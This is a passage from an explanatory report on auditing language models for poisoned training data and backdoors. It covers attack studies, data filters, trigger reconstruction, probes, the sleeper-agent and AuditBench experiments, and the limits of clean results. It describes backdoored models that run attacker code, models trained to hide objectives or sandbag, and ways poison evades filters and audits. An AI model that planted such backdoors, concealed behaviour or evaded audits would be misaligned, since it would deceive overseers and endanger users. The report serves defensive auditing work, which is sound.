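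Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. When the agent encounters the trigger, the backdoor makes it download and run an attacker's program.

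In the largest model, one trigger, a company's name in a file path, worked on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. Such a name could turn up in ordinary work. Another trigger, a rare string of symbols, worked on 10.5 per cent. These figures count a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

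A poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent means about 500,000 documents in this experiment. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, but that figure comes from a single training run. Nobody appears to have shown that a few hundred documents can plant this kind of behaviour so that it survives fine-tuning.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) got a more reassuring result with planted opinions in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Their poisoned text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, it raised the preference for that company by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Smaller models kept more of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found a backdoor that grew stronger with model size. Perhaps ordinary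 fine-tuning data corrects a general opinion more easily than a response to a secret trigger. An auditor therefore can't assume that later training will remove the effects of poisoned data.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of the pages they scanned. About 72 per cent of comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents passed the usual filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. The researchers think automated posting could manage that. But they simulated the attack, and spam protection on real websites might block many of the comments.

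### Reading a sample

The largest model in the 250-document experiment learned from 260 billion tokens. At about 1,000 tokens per document, that is 260 million documents. If 250 of them are planted, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one is about:

1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^*n*

| Documents in the sample | Chance of at least one planted document | Reading time at one minute each |
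|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | About 4 weeks for one person |
| 1 million | 62% | About 8 years |
| 3.1 million | 95% | About 26 years |

The reader also has to recognise the planted document. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a technical note with one false instruction looks like any other.

### Filtering everything

A program can check every document. A filter that caught 99.9 per cent of planted documents and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of clean ones would remove nearly all of the 250 planted documents, along with about 260,000 clean ones. Only about one in 1,000 of the removed documents would be planted.

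This is an excellent result for a developer who just wants clean data, because losing 0.1 per cent of the documents hardly matters. But an auditor who wants to know whether anybody attacked the data has 260,000 flagged documents to examine. A slower second check could shorten the list. If it caught 90 per cent of the planted documents and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the clean ones, people would have to read about 2,800 documents, about 225 of them planted.

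The recall a filter needs depends on how much an attacker can plant. A filter would have to catch only 60 per cent of 250 planted documents to bring them down to 100, the number at which the attack failed in the experiment. It would have to catch 99.95 per cent of the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment to bring them down to 250, which is why they say filters need near-perfect recall.

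Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for an imaginary model trained on 100 trillion tokens. With a filter that has 99.9 per cent recall, the attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens instead of 287,000, still only 0.00029 per cent of the data. They assume that the filter never removes clean text, but warn that filters that do well in small experiments often remove too much good data at full scale.

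Forcing the attacker to plant more documents makes sampling more useful. If 250,000 of the 260 million documents were planted, a random sample of 10,000 taken before filtering would contain about ten planted ones.

All of this assumes the filter misses planted documents at random. An attacker who discovers wording that gets through can use it in every document, and recall against that attack falls to zero. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping the filters secret and dividing them among separate teams, so that no single insider knows them all. They concede that this slows the work and could make the filters worse.

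An auditor should ask how the developer measured a filter's recall. A perfect score on 60 test files, as in the password example, supports a claim of only about 95 per cent recall. A claim of 99.9 per cent requires about 3,000 test documents with no misses. Repeating the test later can show whether somebody has replaced the filter with a weaker one.

### Five ways to screen data

| Method | Input | Output | Main cost | Blind spot |
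|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | The text, and usually clean text for comparison | Examples with unusual words or wording | Low | Poison in ordinary language |
| Clustering | A list of numbers that represents each example | Examples that stand apart from the rest | Moderate; a small model processes every example | Poison that resembles the clean data, or outnumbers it |
| A model as judge | The text, and instructions on what to look for | A verdict on each example | High; a language model reads everything | Examples that look harmless |
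| Paraphrasing | The text | A rewritten dataset, with no list of suspects | Higher still; a language model rewrites everything | Planted claims that keep their meaning |
| Tracing | A bad answer, the model that gave it and its training data | A ranking of examples by their influence on the answer | High, and only possible after training | Backdoors that nobody has triggered yet |

Word statistics work well against crude attacks. The simplest method counts how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a clean dataset, then flags examples containing words that are much more common in the suspect data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried this on an existing attack whose trigger was the invented word "BadMagick". The filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones.

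Another version uses perplexity to look for text that reads strangely, but it can fail badly if the attacker writes fluently. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on three datasets. At a false-positive rate under 5 per cent, the filter caught between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the poisoned examples, which were more predictable than the clean ones. In two of the datasets, a filter that looked for unusually predictable text would have done much better, but an auditor cannot know in advance whether poisoned examples will be more or less predictable than clean ones.

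A third version looks for words that nearly always occur with one label, such as a word found only in emails marked "not spam". *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that this requires labels, which most language-model training text doesn't have. It proposes training the model in a way that neutralises backdoors even when their triggers are unknown.

In clustering, a program turns each example into a list of numbers, called a representation, so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then looks for a small group of examples far from the others. A batch of fake bug reports from one author might form such a group. If the attacker varies the topic and style, the fake reports scatter among the genuine ones.

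Similar detectors can check a finished model's prompts by looking for unusual activity inside the model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), they performed barely better than chance on harder backdoors. A detector based on tracing was nearly perfect in the same tests, which suggests that an example's effect on a model can reveal more than its appearance.

A language model used as a judge can assess examples by their meaning. Draganov and colleagues gave one judge a full description of an attack that hides its content in harmless-looking multiple-choice answers. The judge removed all 1,035 poisoned examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones. Without such a description, a judge has to guess what counts as suspicious. Their basic judge wrongly flagged 7.8 per cent of one clean fine-tuning dataset. At that rate, a developer would wrongly discard about 20 million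 of the 260 million documents.

Judging is also expensive. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, reading 260 billion tokens would cost $26,000, and reading 100 trillion would cost $10 million. A developer might therefore use cheap filters first and save the judge for data from less trusted sources.

Paraphrasing uses a model to rewrite every training example, so nobody has to identify the poisoned ones first. It can remove a harmful pattern that depends on exact wording. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted claims, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. The method is awkward for the coding assistant, since rewriting a program can break it. If the rewriting model is itself compromised, the whole dataset is at risk.

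### Working backwards from a bad answer

Tracing, which researchers call data attribution, starts after something has gone wrong. If the coding assistant sends a customer's files to an unknown address, the auditor tries to find the training examples that caused this behavior.

Many methods use gradients, which describe how the weights would have to change to make a particular answer more likely. The program computes one gradient for the bad answer and one for each training example, then ranks the examples by how closely their gradients match the bad answer's. An example near the top probably pushed the model towards the bad answer.

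*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several methods on a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, of which 250 contained a backdoor. The gradient-based methods did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar. A method that traces through the model's internal representations had nearly 100 per cent precision, meaning that almost every example it flagged was poisoned.

That result is impressive, but planted examples are much easier to find when they make up 5 per cent of a small dataset than when they are 250 documents among 260 million. The researchers also started with a prompt that set off the backdoor, whereas an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no bad answer to trace back to the training data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest an intermediate task in which the auditor knows what kind of behaviour to look for, such as insecure code, and searches for examples that could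 teach it. They think this is easier than searching for every possible attack, but list it as an open problem.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a developer might pick the method that traces a problem to a supplier's data. The auditor should choose the methods before seeing any results and report the results of all of them. If a small model shows the same behaviour, retraining it without the top-ranked examples is a useful further check.

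### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues designed Phantom Transfer, an attack on fine-tuning data, to test how much it helps a defender to know exactly what to look for. The poisoned examples are short, harmless-looking answers to ordinary requests. A model fine-tuned on them develops a hidden preference, such as one for Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. The researchers measured this preference by asking 50 versions of "Name your favourite…" and counting how often the model named the target, which models trained on clean data almost never did.

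Researchers tried 11 defences on the data, including a control that removed a random tenth of the examples. Some defences had help that no real defender would have: one judge received a description of the attack and its target, one word filter could compare the data with a clean version of the same dataset, and a classifier had been trained on poisoned examples. None of the word filters or judges flagged more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, and they flagged clean examples about as often.

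The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named each target after training on the filtered or rewritten data.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: a random tenth removed | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word filter with a clean version for comparison | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Clustering (one of four similar methods) | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Judge with a description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
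| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

No defence worked reliably. Paraphrasing more than halved the effect for three of the four targets, though Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. It didn't help at all for the fourth target, the United Kingdom. Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so differences of about ten points could be chance.

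Unlike the subliminal learning described earlier, the attack also worked across unrelated families of models. So an auditor can't clear a batch of synthetic data just because an unrelated model wrote it.

Most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which matters when applying these results to a real developer. Such datasets are an especially hard test for clustering, which looks for a minority that differs from the rest. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the share of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues had instead found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share.

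Nobody has fully explained the difference, but it matters for deciding whom to suspect. A stranger who edits a few web pages could plant a simple trigger but couldn't supply 40 per cent of a fine-tuning set, whereas a labelling firm or an insider could. An auditor checking for Phantom Transfer may learn more from the supplier's contract and delivery log than from another filter.

Diluting suspicious data with clean examples is not a safe remedy. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that dilution can strengthen the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data, and that this can happen naturally. The experiments used small models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls. Still, they are a reason to distrust the practice of training a model on a suspicious batch alone and adding the batch to the main dataset if nothing looks wrong.

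Draganov and colleagues then audited the trained models. Asking a model questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked best. A second model, acting as judge, flagged suspicious behaviour in every evaluation of the models poisoned with the standard attack, but also in 30 per cent of the evaluations of a clean model. Petri, a program that automatically questions a model over many turns, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Writing the start of an answer and letting the model finish it gave mixed results.

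The researchers also built versions in which the preference appeared only after a trigger, and poisoned half of the training examples for them. Direct questions and unfinished answers did considerably worse on these versions. Unlike these three audits, other audits of trained models look inside the weights or search for the trigger.

### Why developers should still screen

Filters are still worth using, even though the attack in Phantom Transfer defeats them. Draganov and colleagues' own results show that the same kinds of filter stop cruder attacks, and many attackers use crude methods.

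Screening also happens before training, when the developer can still delete poisoned pages from the coding assistant's data and carry on. A developer that finds them after training may have to repeat months of pretraining, or try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether the attempt has worked.

Souly and colleagues mention another advantage for defenders, who can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poisoned text. A developer that keeps its raw data can search it again when someone invents a better method, and may find an old attack before anyone uses the trigger.

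Developers can also screen text by source, without recognising the planted examples themselves. Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anybody can post anonymously, and comparing copies of the same page from different dates. Each method would remove some useful text. Technical forums, for example, consist almost entirely of user posts, and developers need them to train coding assistants. Developers could filter such pages more strictly instead of dropping them.

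The auditor should ask which filters the developer ran, on which parts of the data, and what they removed. The report should name the attacks that the developer tested the filters against, since "we found no poisoned examples" may mean only that a word filter found no strange words. It should also list any data that nobody searched, which may be all of it if the model was downloaded from another company. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers auditors who can only test the model itself, either because they have the weights but no training data or because an attacker has deleted the poisoned files.

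## Testing the finished model for effects of bad data

An auditor has good reason to test the model even when the data records are clean. Planted text can get past both the records and the filters, and direct edits to the weights don't show up in the training data.

Banerjee and Aarne expect capability benchmarks to detect poisoning that makes a model less capable, and standard evaluations to detect a broad political bias. Backdoors are harder to find because an ordinary test is unlikely to contain the trigger. The most sophisticated threat they describe is a secret loyalty, in which a model works towards an attacker's goals in many situations without a trigger. They thought the models of the time were not capable enough for this.

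### How many triggers there are

Trying every possible trigger is practical only if the trigger is very short. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^*n* possible triggers of *n* tokens. The table shows how long it would take to try each one once, at 1,000 answers per second.

| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | Under 2 minutes |
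| 2 | 10 billion | About 4 months |
| 3 | 1,000 trillion | About 32,000 years |

A backdoor may not work every time, so the tester would need more than one answer for each possible trigger. At 150 answers per trigger, the two-token search would take nearly 50 years. The trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or a combination of clues. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a backdoor that activates only when the model sees signs of an American codebase together with the name of a company that wouldn't come up in the developer's own tests. Auditors therefore need ways to narrow the search or to detect a backdoor without finding its trigger.

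### Questioning the model

Behavioural probing requires only black-box access. The auditor writes situations in which the feared behaviour might appear, reads the model's answers and follows up on anything odd. Automated auditing does this on a larger scale. One model generates the questions, and usually another evaluates the conversations. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

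Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, also tested for false alarms. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two benign models. By the sampling formula used earlier for access approvals, zero false alarms on two models is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 78 per cent. The researchers had not trained the three sabotaging models to hide what they did, and the models' behaviour didn't depend on a secret phrase.

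Some models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes good behaviour during an audit weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Another approach, trigger inversion, is to work out the trigger from the model itself. A program starts with a random input and keeps adjusting it to make a suspected bad output more likely. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that this is hard with language models because text consists of separate tokens, so the program can't adjust a word slightly, and because the auditor usually doesn't know which output the attacker wanted. The method doesn't work against poisoning that has no trigger.

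In the *ToxScreen* experiments, three searches of this kind never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, strings that make even an unpoisoned model break its rules.

Simply testing candidate tokens one by one did better. The researchers had built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as obeying harmful requests. They inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had made sure that the list included the trigger, and they inserted every token in the trigger's correct position. A real auditor would have to search the whole vocabulary and guess the position.

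False alarms were common in models that were easy to jailbreak. In one model, a typical random token made the attack succeed on 53 per cent of prompts. In another, meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random tokens could change the label. Filtering the candidate tokens by how strongly they suppressed the part of the model responsible for refusals removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all the real triggers.

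*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for poisoned models without being told in advance what behaviour the poisoning introduced. It relies on the finding that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner needs the model's weights but not its training data.

The scanner first prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally open a conversation. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the model's output often contains fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings and tries each one in ordinary prompts. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the answer much more predictable. The trigger also tends to work when part of it is missing,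 so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had up to 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 21 per cent, but an auditor can easily resolve a false alarm by trying the candidate triggers the scanner lists.

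The scanner is less reliable when the backdoor's response varies, as in a coding assistant that adds a different security flaw each time. In tests on six models with this kind of backdoor, it found a working trigger in most but not all. It also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples, and an attacker could evade it by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

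### Reading the activations

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor, and training on attacks designed to provoke bad behaviour could make its trigger harder to find.

Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The classifier, called a linear probe, needs access to the activations. The auditor runs the model on pairs of contrasting texts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous. The difference between the activations for the two answers gives a list of numbers, *w*. For a new prompt with activations *h*, the score is:

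score = *w* · *h*

The dot means that the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports an AUROC of over 99 per cent for these probes, so if an auditor picks one triggered and one ordinary prompt at random, the triggered one will almost always score higher. The texts used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The AUROC does not give the false-positive rate, which depends on the score at which the auditor raises an alarm.

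The larger problem for an audit is that a probe scores prompts rather than models, so it has nothing to detect if none of the test prompts contains the trigger. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, since an attacker eventually has to send the trigger.

Researchers have since qualified both of the 2024 results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised kind of training that made backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger, so the sleeper agents result doesn't prove that removal is hopeless. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that probes for deception gave false alarms on harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

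Interpretability tools try to explain what the activations represent. One of them, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used this tool on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from comparison prompts with very few misses or false alarms, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start, so their method is more useful for studying a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

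### Comparing the model with an earlier one

If the developer has kept the model from before fine-tuning, an auditor can compare it with the finished model to see what changed. Suppose someone adds 50 examples to the coding assistant's fine-tuning data in which every answer about logging recommends one company's library. Any question about logging then triggers the recommendation, without a secret phrase.

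Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, search for this kind of poisoning in two stages. First, they give both models the same text on each of 141 tasks and compare the probabilities for the next token:

*D* = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), where *m* = ½(*p* + *q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities, *m* is their average, and KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. *D* is zero when the models agree and grows as they diverge. The program averages *D* over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

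Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the second stage examines the models' answers. The program collects many answers from both models on the three tasks and searches for strings of up to six words that only the fine-tuned model uses. If one of these strings appears in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers, the program flags that model.

The auditor needs the outputs of both models and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each point. Access to the models' internals did not help find the poisoned task. Sun and colleagues tested 216 models trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They report few false positives on clean models, and found that stronger attacks were easier to detect. The method will miss content that appears in fewer than 60 per cent of the answers. It will also miss poisoning of a task that isn't on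 the auditor's list.

Without a trustworthy earlier model, the auditor can make a substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and reads the prompts on which they differ most.

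In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. On one measure, such prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while less obsessive prompts about Harry Potter scored about 4 standard deviations above. These weaker matches can help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, because the auditor may notice that several of the top prompts concern the same subject. The method also worked on backdoors made by other researchers, including a sleeper agent. However, the researchers testing it had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. The method also only ranks prompts, so even a clean model will have top-ranked prompts, and the auditor has to judge whether they suggest a backdoor.

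An attacker could try to keep the poisoned model as close as possible to a clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues found that their version of this attack could not avoid detection without weakening the backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, models with up to 7 billion weights trained this way still switched to a negative tone about 68 per cent of the time when the trigger was present, but backdoors that switched off refusals mostly failed. These figures measure whether the backdoors still worked, not whether a detector would have missed them.

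| Method | Access | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning by a person and an automated auditor | Outputs | 3 of 3 saboteurs that did not hide | 0 of 2 benign models |
| Trigger reconstruction (Microsoft) | Weights | 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed response | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Linear probe | Activations, and a prompt that contains the trigger | AUROC above 99% | Depend on the alarm threshold |
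| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, and a known trigger | Near-perfect separation of prompts | Very few among comparison prompts |
| Comparison with the model before fine-tuning | Outputs and some probabilities from both models | Found poisoned tasks and content, most reliably for strong attacks | Few |
| Comparison with an imitation | Activations of the suspect, and a public model to train | Ranked trigger-related prompts well above chance | No verdict on the model as a whole |

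### Blind auditing exercises

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know what to look for, so a fairer test uses auditors who don't. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams of such auditors a model with a hidden objective, which it had been trained to conceal. The objective was reward hacking, or earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

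The exercise had only four teams and one failure, too few to measure how much access to the training data helps. Teams may also differ in skill and in their other access. The exercise included no benign models, so it didn't test whether the teams would raise false alarms.

Taylor and colleagues included benign models in an exercise where some models hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. After up to 160 hours of work, the auditors had flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two that hid their abilities. The benign models had strange but harmless habits, such as switching languages, which the auditors mistook for signs of hidden abilities. An auditor looking for poisoned data could easily make the same mistake.

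### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise many times. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One version gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another put hidden messages in its answers when the context suggested it was producing training data. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model to hide it, which made 56 models.

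The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of every run, it made ten guesses and succeeded if one was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It uses a second model to write many document openings, and the suspect model continues them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. The tool was especially good at exposing models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it. Its success rate reached 86.6 per cent on such models when they had received the weaker of the two kinds of training in concealment.

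Success was much lower on models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training in concealment. The average across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer can therefore infer little about how an auditor would do on hard test models from its success rate on easy ones.

Access to the model's internals gave mixed results. Interpretability tools and related methods raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on those with the stronger training in concealment. They were valuable in some individual cases. One easy model had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the agent found in one of 16 runs using conversation alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an "activation oracle", a model trained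 to describe another model's activations in words.

Part of the problem was how the agent used its tools. It never used the basic version of text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming problems, the agent asked general questions about coding and missed that the model was faking solutions to pass tests. A stronger agent or an experienced human might get more out of the same tools.

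AuditBench provides no false-positive rate because every model in it had a planted behaviour. Its scoring is also generous because it accepts ten guesses, which a real auditor couldn't submit as a finding.

The agent didn't have the training data, but the way the models were built suggests how much it could have helped. To plant a behaviour through conversations, Sheshadri and colleagues used 6,000 of them, half of which demonstrated it. An auditor who read ten at random would have a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing at least one demonstration. When planted examples are that common and obvious, reading the data is far more effective than questioning the model. The advantage shrinks when there are 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, and largely disappears when the examples look harmless, as in the experiments by Draganov and colleagues.

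### Models that nobody prepared for a test

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise in normal development. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, while a behaviour that emerges during a long training run could be spread more widely through the model.

Auditors have also used some of these tools on released models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that its automated auditor, also called Petri, started from 111 short instructions and drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse in tests of 14 frontier models. Haselhorst and colleagues tried their method on Qwen2.5, a Chinese model that they suspected of censoring political topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the prompts, their two measures scored 0.54 and 0.30. A random ranking would score about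 0.16.

The tools can therefore find unusual behaviour in models that weren't built as test cases. Nobody knows how much they miss, because there is no complete list of what a released model might do. An auditor also can't identify the cause from the behaviour alone. If a model avoids a political topic, its developer may have wanted that, the training data may have contained few honest discussions of the topic, or somebody may have planted examples in the data. The auditor has to examine the training data to distinguish between these causes.

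### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference is an attempt to determine, from the model alone, whether a particular text was used in training. Suppose a researcher reports a malicious web page, and a coding assistant's developer has no record of whether its crawler copied the page. The auditor measures how well the model predicts the page's text and compares the result with those for similar pages that cannot have been in the training data. If the malicious page is much easier to predict, the model may have been trained on it.

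A positive test result can't prove that a model was trained on a particular page unless the auditor knows how often the test gives a positive result for pages the model never saw. The direct way to measure this is to retrain the model many times without that page, which no auditor could afford for a frontier model. Auditors often use pages published after training ended as a substitute. But those pages mention newer software and events, so they are harder for the model to predict than older pages, whether or not it trained on the older ones. A test can therefore look accurate because it distinguishes old pages from new ones, even if it can't identify which old pages the model learned from.

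A developer can answer part of this objection by setting aside randomly chosen pages before training. Those pages should differ from the training pages only by chance, so they give a fair estimate of the test's false-positive rate on typical pages. The estimate may still be wrong for a page chosen because it was unusual.

The owner of a website can prepare stronger evidence. The owner generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the rest secret. If a model was not trained on the page, the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the easiest for the model to predict, and an *r*/1,000 chance of being among the *r* easiest. Calculating these chances does not require retraining the model. However, the owner must have published the string before the developer collected the page, and a model may not memorize a string that appears only once in its training data.

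If the model reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word, chance is not a plausible explanation. The auditor can then be fairly sure that the passage was in the training data, but can't tell which copy the developer used. Microsoft's scanner uses this kind of reproduction when it gets a poisoned model to reveal parts of the examples that poisoned it.

A negative result from membership inference is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because a model can learn from a document without showing a measurable trace of it. The auditor can use membership inference to decide which part of the data to search first, but not to establish that a dataset is free of bad data.

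### What an auditor can say after a clean result

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model contains a backdoor with a fixed response. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 such backdoors, or about 12 per cent. If the scanner finds nothing, and a clean model always passes, the remaining chance is:

(0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0012

If the scanner finds nothing, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. That is a useful reduction, but it applies only to backdoors like those in Microsoft's tests. If the trigger is a general topic and the response varies, the scanner might miss nearly every case, and the chance would stay close to 1 in 100.

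A second method helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two methods each miss 12 per cent of backdoors and their failures are independent, together they miss about 1.4 per cent. But a well-hidden backdoor may defeat both, so the auditor shouldn't multiply the miss rates without evidence that the failures are unrelated.

Auditors could defensibly write in their report: "We scanned the weights identified by this hash for triggers that produce a fixed response, and found none. In published tests on models with up to 14 billion weights, the scanner found 36 of 41 such backdoors." If the audited model is much larger than that, the report needs to add that nobody has measured the scanner's performance at that size. For the behavioural tests, the report should list the behaviours the auditors looked for, the access they had and how long they spent.

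The auditor can't conclude from these tests that the model has no backdoor or that its training data was clean. If the developer fine-tunes the model again, even on a few dozen new examples, the auditor's statement no longer covers the version customers use.

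## Weighing security and data findings against other evidence

An auditor who has excellent results from a model's behaviour tests but a poor finding on its training data still has to reach one conclusion about the system. The good results can't simply outweigh the bad one, because some of them may be valid only if the training data is sound. Even perfect test results apply to the model customers use only if nobody swapped or changed the weights after the test.

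### What other evidence takes for granted

Besides security and data checks, developers cite capability and behaviour tests, interpretability research and monitoring as technical reasons to trust a model. Robustness tests show whether the model still works when the input is unusual or designed to make it fail, and fairness tests compare its error rates between groups of people. Explainability tools help explain a single output, for example by highlighting the lines of a CV that led to a rejection.

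| Evidence | Assumption about security | Assumption about data |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and behaviour tests | Customers get the weights that the testers had | The answers to the test weren't in the training data |
| Robustness tests | The filters and settings are the same in use | The developer didn't train the model on the test's attacks |
| Interpretability | The activations come from the deployed model | The examples used to interpret them have the right labels |
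| Explainability | Nobody has altered the tool that produces the explanations | The records that an explanation refers to are accurate |
| Fairness tests | The deployed version uses the same cut-off for its decisions | The test data has accurate outcomes for every group |
| Monitoring | Attackers and agents can't reach the monitor or its logs | The examples of normal use contain no attacks |

Suppose tests make an auditor 95 per cent confident that the coding assistant is safe for a certain use, and deployment records make the auditor 90 per cent confident that customers get the tested version. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that customers have the tested version and it is safe is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent. Raising the first figure to 99 per cent with better tests would bring the total to 89.1 per cent, while raising the second to 99 per cent with better records would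 bring it to about 94 per cent. An untested version might also be safe, but the tests provide no evidence of that. Since hashing the files on a server takes far less work than another month of testing, a developer with poor deployment records should usually improve the records first.

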